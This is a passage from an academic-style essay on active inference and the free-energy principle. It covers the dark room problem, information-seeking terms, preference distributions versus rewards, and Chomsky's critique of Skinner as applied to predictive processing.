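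The result supports the idea that curiosity can make up for shortsighted planning, but it rests on strong assumptions. Preferences must be strong enough that information does not distract the agent. By one measure, the agent with the information term must also choose at least as well as the naive one. Every action the agents take must yield at least 2 nats of information, slightly more than they would get from settling a question with seven equally likely answers. The rat's cue yields only 0.69 nats, so the theorem does not cover the standard example of a curious agent. Lowering the upper limit on possible losses also doesn't guarantee a smaller actual loss.

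The information term is harder to justify as a stand-in for sophisticated inference. An agent that foresees how it will use an observation already values useful information correctly, and the extra term rewards the same information again. Wei warns that such an agent may gather too much information unless its preferences are strong. The defender can therefore explain people who read poetry or take a last trip in two ways. Their curiosity may show that humans value information for itself, or that they follow a rule that works well in most situations but fails in some.

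*Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) argues for expected free energy because it combines reward-seeking, sensitivity to information and aversion to risk in a single score. The paper also acknowledges that a suitably tuned reward function can make a reward maximizer behave exactly like the active inference agent in a simulation. The advantage of expected free energy is then its convenience and transparency, since the designer of the reward maximizer has to work out the tuning.

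### The probable and the valuable

Samuel Gershman and Nathaniel Daw objected in 2012 that a probable outcome need not be a valuable one. Sims illustrates this with their examples of the first amphibian on land and a poor woman with a winning lottery ticket. Translating preferences into rewards sharpens the objection, because if reward is the logarithm of probability, anything rare is unrewarding.

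Suppose the woman has been poor on 999 days out of 1,000. If these frequencies serve as her preferences, wealth has a reward of −6.91 and poverty a reward of almost 0, so she should throw the ticket away. If her preference distribution instead gives wealth a probability of 0.7 and poverty 0.3, the rewards are −0.36 and −1.20, and she collects her winnings. The defenders reply that C works in the second way and does not record past frequencies.

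The grid world shows that this reply is coherent. Agents with a hard final goal put nearly all their preference on a corner where they spent 14.2% of their time. They preferred that corner before they had ever been there, and time spent in other squares did not change the preference.

But the reply weakens the connection between preferences and survival. Friston's argument that organisms persist by staying mostly within a few states gave a reason to think that an animal is built to seek its usual states. Sweeney and colleagues still explain preferred outcomes as those characteristic of the kind of system an agent is, while treating the preference distribution as fixed from outside. Being on land, however, was not characteristic of any of the first amphibian's ancestors.

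A defender can say that the amphibian's preferences concern food and oxygen rather than places. On this view, land was a new way to reach old goals, and money is a means to the warmth and security that the woman's ancestors also sought. This explains both examples well, but it is less convincing when the goal itself is new, as when someone comes to care about proving a theorem or restoring an old motorcycle. The defender has to connect such goals to older ones or accept that people acquire preferences during their lives. The second option requires an explanation of how people acquire preferences that doesn't imply they want whatever they do often.

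### A program that kept moving down

Programs that use rewards and programs that use preferences can behave very differently even when their mathematics looks alike. Da Costa and colleagues report that active inference has often matched reinforcement learning and sometimes beaten it, especially when the environment keeps changing. They also describe how Noor Sajid and colleagues compared active inference with Thompson sampling, a method in which the agent draws one plausible guess about the world and acts as if it were true. The two kinds of agent behaved similarly when their preferences concerned outcomes. Without any reward, both chose actions that gained information, so active inference is not the only way to get a curious agent.

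The results were less favorable in *Deconstructing deep active inference*, where Champion, Grześ and colleagues built an agent out of deep neural networks. They tested it on dSprites, a task where the agent uses four actions to move a simple shape around an image. A version that maximized reward solved the task, but a version that minimized expected free energy almost always moved the shape down.

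The two versions differed only in the information term. The agent had one network that predicted the next state from its action and another that estimated the state from the next image. The information term improved the score when the two networks agreed. The agent in effect found a dark room by repeating a single action until it could predict the result very well and the networks agreed closely. Moving down was the best action to repeat because its average reward was zero, while the other actions had negative rewards.

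Champion and colleagues show in simulation that the information term used in their deep agents can sometimes reward losing information. The rat's information term did the reverse, scoring a plan higher when the rat expected an observation to change its beliefs. An earlier version of the work, *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023), tested five definitions of expected free energy and also left open how to write the information term for deep networks.

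The failure is evidence against a particular formula, not against curiosity in general. A different deep agent, by Zafeirios Fountas and colleagues, solves dSprites with its own version of expected free energy, although Champion and colleagues object that its derivation relies on unproved assumptions. Still, an agent with a term labeled "epistemic value" can end up doing the most predictable thing available, so a defender who says that active inference agents are curious by nature has to specify the formula.

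### Learning preferences from others

In most of these experiments the designer writes the preferences. Torresan and colleagues mention two alternatives. Noor Sajid and colleagues let an agent build up preferences from its own experience, which raises the problem of the visitor who keeps ordering spaghetti. Jin Young Shin, Cheolhyeong Kim and Hyung Ju Hwang use a method that learns the preference distribution from experts. This resembles inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers the rewards that would explain someone's observed behavior.

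The learner can't get the right preferences just by counting the expert's visits to each square. An expert who crosses the grid in four moves spends one step in each of five squares, so a count gives the starting corner the same preference as the goal. The learner has to take the order of the squares into account, as with a trail of goals, or work out which square the expert was trying to reach. A program that learns from an expert also takes on the expert's preferences, including a preference for caves if the expert has one, which leaves open where the expert's preferences came from.

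A language model first learns to imitate human text, and developers then train it to earn higher rewards, often with a penalty for straying from the original model. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), Korbak, Perez and Buckley show that the ideal result of training with this penalty gives each text a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(r/β), where r is the text's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. The original model acts as a prior and the reward as evidence. Suppose a model gives two answers with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the rarer answer has a reward 1 higher. The rarer answer's probability rises to 0.23 when β is 1 and to 0.86 when β is 0.25, while a model that only maximized reward would always give it. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) uses the same result to explain where the penalty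 comes from. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) extends the proof to the sequences of states that an agent passes through, and notes that the equivalence was already known in research on control. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adopts the Bayesian reading but cautions that, in practice, an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping the training early.

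## Skinner's self-reinforcement: whether the replies explain behavior

A simulated agent's preferences are written in its program, so anyone can look them up. Theorists mostly have to infer an animal's preferences from its behavior, and if they then use those preferences to explain the same behavior, the explanation is circular. Psychologists and linguists argued about this kind of circularity in the 1950s. Sun and Firestone worry that defenders of predictive processing are repeating the losing side's mistake.

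### Reinforcement inside and outside the box

The behaviorist psychologist B. F. Skinner explained behavior by an animal's surroundings and the past consequences of its actions, without appealing to thoughts or wishes. In his basic experiment, a rat in a box pressed a bar, received a food pellet, and then pressed more often. Skinner called the pellet a reinforcer, a stimulus that strengthens the response it follows. In *Verbal Behavior* (1957), he extended the idea to human language.

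The linguist Chomsky (1959), in *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, accepted this definition for experiments with rats. But he pointed out that it makes Skinner's basic law true by definition, since the law is that a response grows stronger when a reinforcer follows it. This does little harm in the laboratory, where the experimenter can identify the reinforcer, such as a food pellet, withhold it and count the lever presses, but outside the laboratory there is often no reinforcer that an observer can identify.

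Skinner wrote that a man talks to himself because of the reinforcement he receives, and that a child who imitates airplanes and streetcars is reinforced automatically. On his account, musicians play what they find it reinforcing to hear, and readers in later centuries can reinforce a writer. Chomsky concluded from such examples that the reinforcing stimulus need not reach the person or even exist, as long as the person imagines it or hopes for it. He objected that "reinforced by" was standing in for "wants", "likes" and "wishes" and hiding the differences between them.

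Skinner had presented the book as an interpretation of familiar facts, not an extrapolation from experiments, but Chomsky's complaint applies to interpretations too. Skinner's terms cover almost none of human speech if we take them in their laboratory sense. If we take them loosely, they are no more scientific than everyday talk of wanting and liking, and often less clear.

Other behaviorists tried to give reinforcement more content by tying it to the reduction of a drive, such as hunger, but experiments soon showed animals learning when no obvious drive was being reduced. Once food was put in a maze, rats that had already explored it without any reward made far fewer errors than rats that had not. Monkeys learned to tell objects apart when their only reward was to look out of a window for 30 seconds. Theorists could explain such results by adding a drive to explore, but Chomsky objected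 that the only evidence for this drive was the learning it was supposed to explain. The dark room problem raises the same question about why a well-fed occupant gets up to look out.

### Predicting that one will leave

Sun and Firestone apply Chomsky's argument to Friston's reply that a dark room is surprising because we do not expect to occupy dark rooms. If the reply means that people's brains contain a prediction such as "I don't linger in dark rooms", it may be false, since it is doubtful that people predict their own lingering. If it means only that people have whatever prediction would make them leave, it is trivially true, and the same explanation would fit anything else people do. One could equally say that we dance because we predict that we won't stay still, or that we give to charity because we predict that we will do good deeds. Some published explanations are similar. Sun and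 Firestone quote a 2018 paper by Allen and Friston, in which people seek company because the brain has a prior that "brains don't like to be alone".

"Prediction" can be used as broadly as "reinforcement" was. Sims quotes a 2015 paper by Giovanni Pezzulo and colleagues, who treat even habits as depending on a simple predictive model, such as "because there is a stimulus, I expect a response". If that counts as a prediction, it is hard to think of behavior that does not involve one.

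The parallel with Skinner is imperfect, though, because active inference has formulas that rule out some behavior even if the theorist may choose the agent's preferences freely. Suppose a woman knows three rooms well. One always has music, one is always silent, and the third has a faulty radio that cuts in and out at random, so she hears music half the time. If her preference distribution gives music a probability of 0.5 and silence 0.3, the average surprise, or cross-entropy, is 0.69 nats in the first room, 1.20 in the second and 0.95 in the third. The third value falls between the other two because it is their average. With nothing left to learn, her expected free energy equals the cross-entropy. Risk is cross-entropy minus entropy, and it is lowest in the third room, at 0.26 nats.

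None of these scores can rank the faulty radio below both other rooms, whatever fixed probabilities we give her for music and silence. Yet many people who are happy with either music or silence would rank it last. Such an observation could count against the theory, and we can make it without knowing in advance what the person expects.

A defender would answer that the woman observes something different in the third room, interrupted music, and gives it a low probability. That is probably true, but Chomsky objected to the same kind of answer in Skinner's account of how stimuli control speech. Skinner held that when someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", subtle properties of the painting control the response. If the person had said "Clashes with the wallpaper", Skinner could have named another property. Chomsky complained that properties are "free for the asking", so we identify the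 stimulus only after hearing the response. To test active inference, we therefore have to decide beforehand what counts as an observation and how probable the agent finds it.

Ordinary decision theory, which works with beliefs and desires, has the same problem. Expected utility is also an average, so it ranks the room with the faulty radio between the others, and its defenders can give the same reply, that an interruption is a separate outcome.

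### Optimism and what it is relative to

Sun and Firestone's second objection is to the defenders' claim that optimistic predictions get people out of the dark room. An optimistic prediction is, roughly, a prediction that what you want will happen, so we can't tell which predictions are optimistic until we know what people want. Predictive processing was supposed to do without any desire except to minimize surprise. Sun and Firestone conclude that it gets agents out of the room only by "smuggling in desires after all", and that these are the same desires we already knew the agents had.

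Defining optimism by what evolution favors would avoid the circularity, but the ascetic who looks forward to a day of solitary meditation is a counterexample. A defender can do better by dropping the word "optimism" and appealing to precision, which on their account is what makes a prediction drive action. We could in principle measure how strongly a prediction resists evidence without asking whether the person likes it. The preferences in the grid world are likewise numbers that anyone can write down without using the word "desire".

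This answers the charge of circularity, but desire may still be present under another name. A number that ranks plans and stays fixed while the agent learns about its world serves the function of a desire.

### A deliberate tautology

In the dialogue by Friston and colleagues, Friston partly accepts that his principle is a tautology. He says that dark-room agents can exist only if they can exist, and that "The tautology here is deliberate". He compares it with natural selection, where a creature is here because it is fit, and is fit because it is here. When Clark raises the point again, Friston answers "Yes and no". He grants that it is a truism that agents which frequent unsurprising states are often in those states, but he thinks the free-energy principle explains how they manage it. Agents can't compute surprise directly, so they have to infer the causes of their sensations, which is why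 animals perceive.

No observation could count against the truism. The claim about perception has some content, but Klein thinks it is very easy to satisfy. He suggests Leibniz was probably the last major philosopher to deny that animals need causal contact with the world to act adaptively.

Klein also finds a gap in the comparison with natural selection. Friston treats existing and being well adapted as interchangeable, but selection requires some existing organisms to be fitter than others. A change in the environment can make an animal sterile without killing it, and an animal that leaves no offspring is a failure in Darwin's terms however long it lives. An animal in the Homeostatic Room could live a long life with little surprise and never reproduce.

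The theory of natural selection also makes testable predictions, which the slogan "survival of the fittest" does not. A biologist can measure birds' beaks and the hardness of the local seeds, then predict which birds will raise more chicks, and the prediction could be wrong. To make a similarly testable prediction with free energy, a researcher would have to estimate an animal's expectations from something other than its choice of room, such as its sense organs or body chemistry, and then predict which room it will leave.

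Friston does name one outcome that would change his mind. At the end of the dialogue, he says he will look for a better model if, "in a few years time", researchers do not have plausible neural accounts, based only on minimizing free energy, of every ability on a list that includes perception, attention, planning and exploration.

The strict 2012 condition, that accounts appeal to free energy alone, makes exploration hard to explain, because Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley later showed that the reward for information does not follow from ordinary free energy. A defender can build that reward into the agent's model as a prior and say that the agent still minimizes only free energy. But if any missing behavior can be added as a prior, the condition excludes very little.

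If the free-energy principle is an idealization that is literally false of the world, as Klein argues, it is even harder to refute. A brain that fails to minimize free energy would not count against it, just as a rough plank does not refute the physics of frictionless planes. But physicists know they have left out friction, and they can measure it and add it back. For the principle to be useful in the same way, its users would need to say what it leaves out of a real brain and how much difference that makes. If it leaves out the mechanism that makes an animal want things, it can't explain why the animal leaves the room.

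### Frameworks, organisms and niches

Seth and colleagues call the principle a framework and deny that it should itself be open to refutation. They cite the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who judged research programs by whether they keep leading to successful new predictions. They would instead test the different versions of expected free energy.

Some versions make different predictions. A person with one move left, like the rat at the end of its trial, could choose between a small reward and a fact they will never be able to use. If people never gave up any reward for such facts, that would count against models with a reward for information, at least for choices like this one, but not against the framework, because its supporters could switch to a version without that term. Evidence can count against a framework only gradually, as it produces fewer successful models than its rivals, and the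 defenders don't say how many failures would be too many.

Sun and Firestone find the appeal to frameworks "a little too clever". They point out that reinforcement was not a falsifiable hypothesis either, but one could still refute the thesis that it captures everything about us. We can therefore ask which mental phenomena the free-energy framework helps to explain. Seth and colleagues' concession about poetry and rollercoasters is reasonable for a framework but awkward for anyone who claims that minimizing prediction error accounts for the whole mind.

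Van de Cruys and colleagues reply more combatively that the usual explanations are circular too, such as the explanation that people do charitable things because they want to act charitably. They object that traditional theories of motivation assume a fixed set of universal goals, such as autonomy and status, whereas predictive processing describes how people learn their goals. On their view, people often infer their values from what they find themselves doing, as well as acting on values they already hold.

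They are right that "because they want to" explains little on its own. But belief–desire explanations gain content when the same desire has to explain several actions. Someone who gives in order to look generous should give less when the donation is anonymous, whereas someone who wants to help should give about as much. A defender of predictive processing can use the same test to ask whether the donor predicts being admired or predicts that other people will be better off. The same evidence then supports both kinds of explanation, so the test gives no reason to replace belief–desire explanations with predictive ones.

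Their most testable claim is that once we specify an organism and its niche, including its body, initial neural structure and initial expectations about the states it should inhabit, everything else must follow from minimizing long-term prediction error. We should then be able to use the theory to predict how the animal will act, resolve apparent conflicts between belief and desire, and revise its expectations. This answers the charge of triviality, because a researcher who fixed the specification in advance could make predictions that turn out to be false.

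Someone might be able to carry out this test on a bacterium. It would be harder with a person, because nobody has a list of a person's initial expectations, and the researcher would also have to decide how long "long-term" is. Sun and Firestone ask whether it means a day, a lifetime or the history of the species. The claim is therefore testable in principle, but a person leaving a comfortable room, the case that started the argument, is among the hardest cases to test.

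Sun and Firestone also ask why anyone should want to redescribe the mind in terms of prediction if the redescription can't be false. Skinner redescribed behavior in terms of reinforcement because he thought inner mental states were unscientific and feared that talk of intentions would bring purposes back into science. Defenders of predictive processing accept inner states, so they need another reason, and most offer unity. As Yon and colleagues put it, any plausible biological system, "whether brain, bacterium or birch tree", behaves as though it has a predictive model of its surroundings. They add that this unity may reduce explanatory power, since what a person has in common with a birch tree does little to explain why the person goes out dancing.

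### Whether desire has disappeared

On Hume's view of motivation, explaining an action takes both a belief and a desire, and neither reduces to the other. Junker and colleagues count any attitude in favor of something as a desire, including the judgment that an action is fair or a chess position good. Anti-Humeans deny that desires are a separate kind of state and hold that beliefs can move people by themselves. Defenders of predictive processing are usually anti-Humeans. They sometimes describe the result as a "desert landscape", a mind that has predictions but no goals, rewards or drives.

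Clark defended a version of this view in 2020. As Junker and colleagues summarize it, a desire is a prediction of what one would observe if one acted in a certain way. Desires are the same kind of thing as other predictions, though they differ in time scale and precision.

Yon and colleagues think this loses something. In their sense, a pattern of activity in a sensory area is belief-like if it tracks what is probable, and a signal in a reward system is desire-like if it tracks what is valuable, even if the person is aware of neither. They do not claim that beliefs and desires are sentences in the head. They suggest that later models, in which an agent has separate predictions about the world and about its own possible actions, could restore the distinction between belief and desire. But they thought in 2020 that the theorists had not taken that step, and that taking it would mean giving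 up part of the promised unity, because it would create a real divide between systems that predict their own future, such as animals, and systems that don't, such as viruses.

Smith and colleagues took much the same step two years later, in response to the worry that the mathematics of active inference has no term for desire. According to Junker and colleagues, Smith's group answers that some terms in expected free energy function as desires in the everyday sense, because the agent acts to make the world match them.

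Junker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the fact that standard programs store preferred outcomes in a separate table from beliefs about the world. The agent ranks its policies against this table, and it can revise its beliefs without changing the table. They argue that a state with both features is best understood as a desire.

Their opponents can quote the textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston, which describes preferences as the agent's beliefs about what it will do and encounter, and so "replaces the notion of value with the notion of (prior) belief". If this is right, a separate table is just a convenient way to store one more set of beliefs.

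How the agent revises its table of preferences helps to decide whether those preferences are a kind of belief. Noor Sajid and colleagues built an agent that learns its preferences by the same counting rule it uses to learn about the world. In a world where it met obstacles more often than the goal, it came to prefer obstacles. Its preferences were a kind of belief about what usually happens, which made them a poor guide to its interests. To avoid this, the agent needs a separate rule for learning preferences. Junker and colleagues conclude that defenders have to choose between a theory with only one kind of state and a theory that explains all of human action.

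### Behavior, mathematics and mechanism

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three claims as one: that predictive agents behave like agents with desires, that the same mathematics describes both kinds of agent, and that the same brain mechanism produces both belief and desire.

The claim about behavior is the easiest to support. An agent that wants food and an agent that stubbornly expects food may both leave the dark room at noon, which doesn't show that either description is wrong. On one reading that Junker and colleagues discuss, the free-energy principle is only the claim that any self-organizing system behaves as if it minimizes free energy. The mechanisms in rocks, oil drops and people could then be entirely different, and people's could include desires.

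The mathematical claim is stronger, but it also does not show which mechanism produces the behavior. Reward is the logarithm of preferred probability, so a designer can convert either into the other. Similarly, a slide rule and a pocket calculator give the same products. The slide rule multiplies by adding logarithms, but the mathematical identity that makes this work does not show how the calculator multiplies.

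Only a claim about mechanism could show that people have no desires. If the brain used one kind of state to do the jobs of both belief and desire, and revised it in one way, Hume would be wrong about us, even if his vocabulary were convenient. Evidence from neuroscience and psychology has to settle this, not a derivation. Junker and colleagues count the empirical success of reinforcement learning and Bayesian decision theory as some support for Hume, because both compute probability and value separately. The support is modest because a model can predict choices well without having the same parts as the brain.

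A more direct test would change an outcome's value without changing its probability. Suppose a rat learns to press a lever for a certain food, and later becomes ill after eating that food somewhere else. It might then press less without having learned anything new about what the lever delivers. Yon and colleagues cite cognitive models that would explain this by separate associations, one between the action and its outcome and the other between the outcome and its value.

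Clark could reply that the rat now predicts illness after the food and also predicts, with high precision, that it will stay well. This would explain why it stops pressing. But each bout of illness would then have to make the rat surer that the food is harmful without weakening its prediction that it will stay well. If its brain revised both predictions in the same way, a rat that was ill often enough would come to expect illness and stop avoiding the food.
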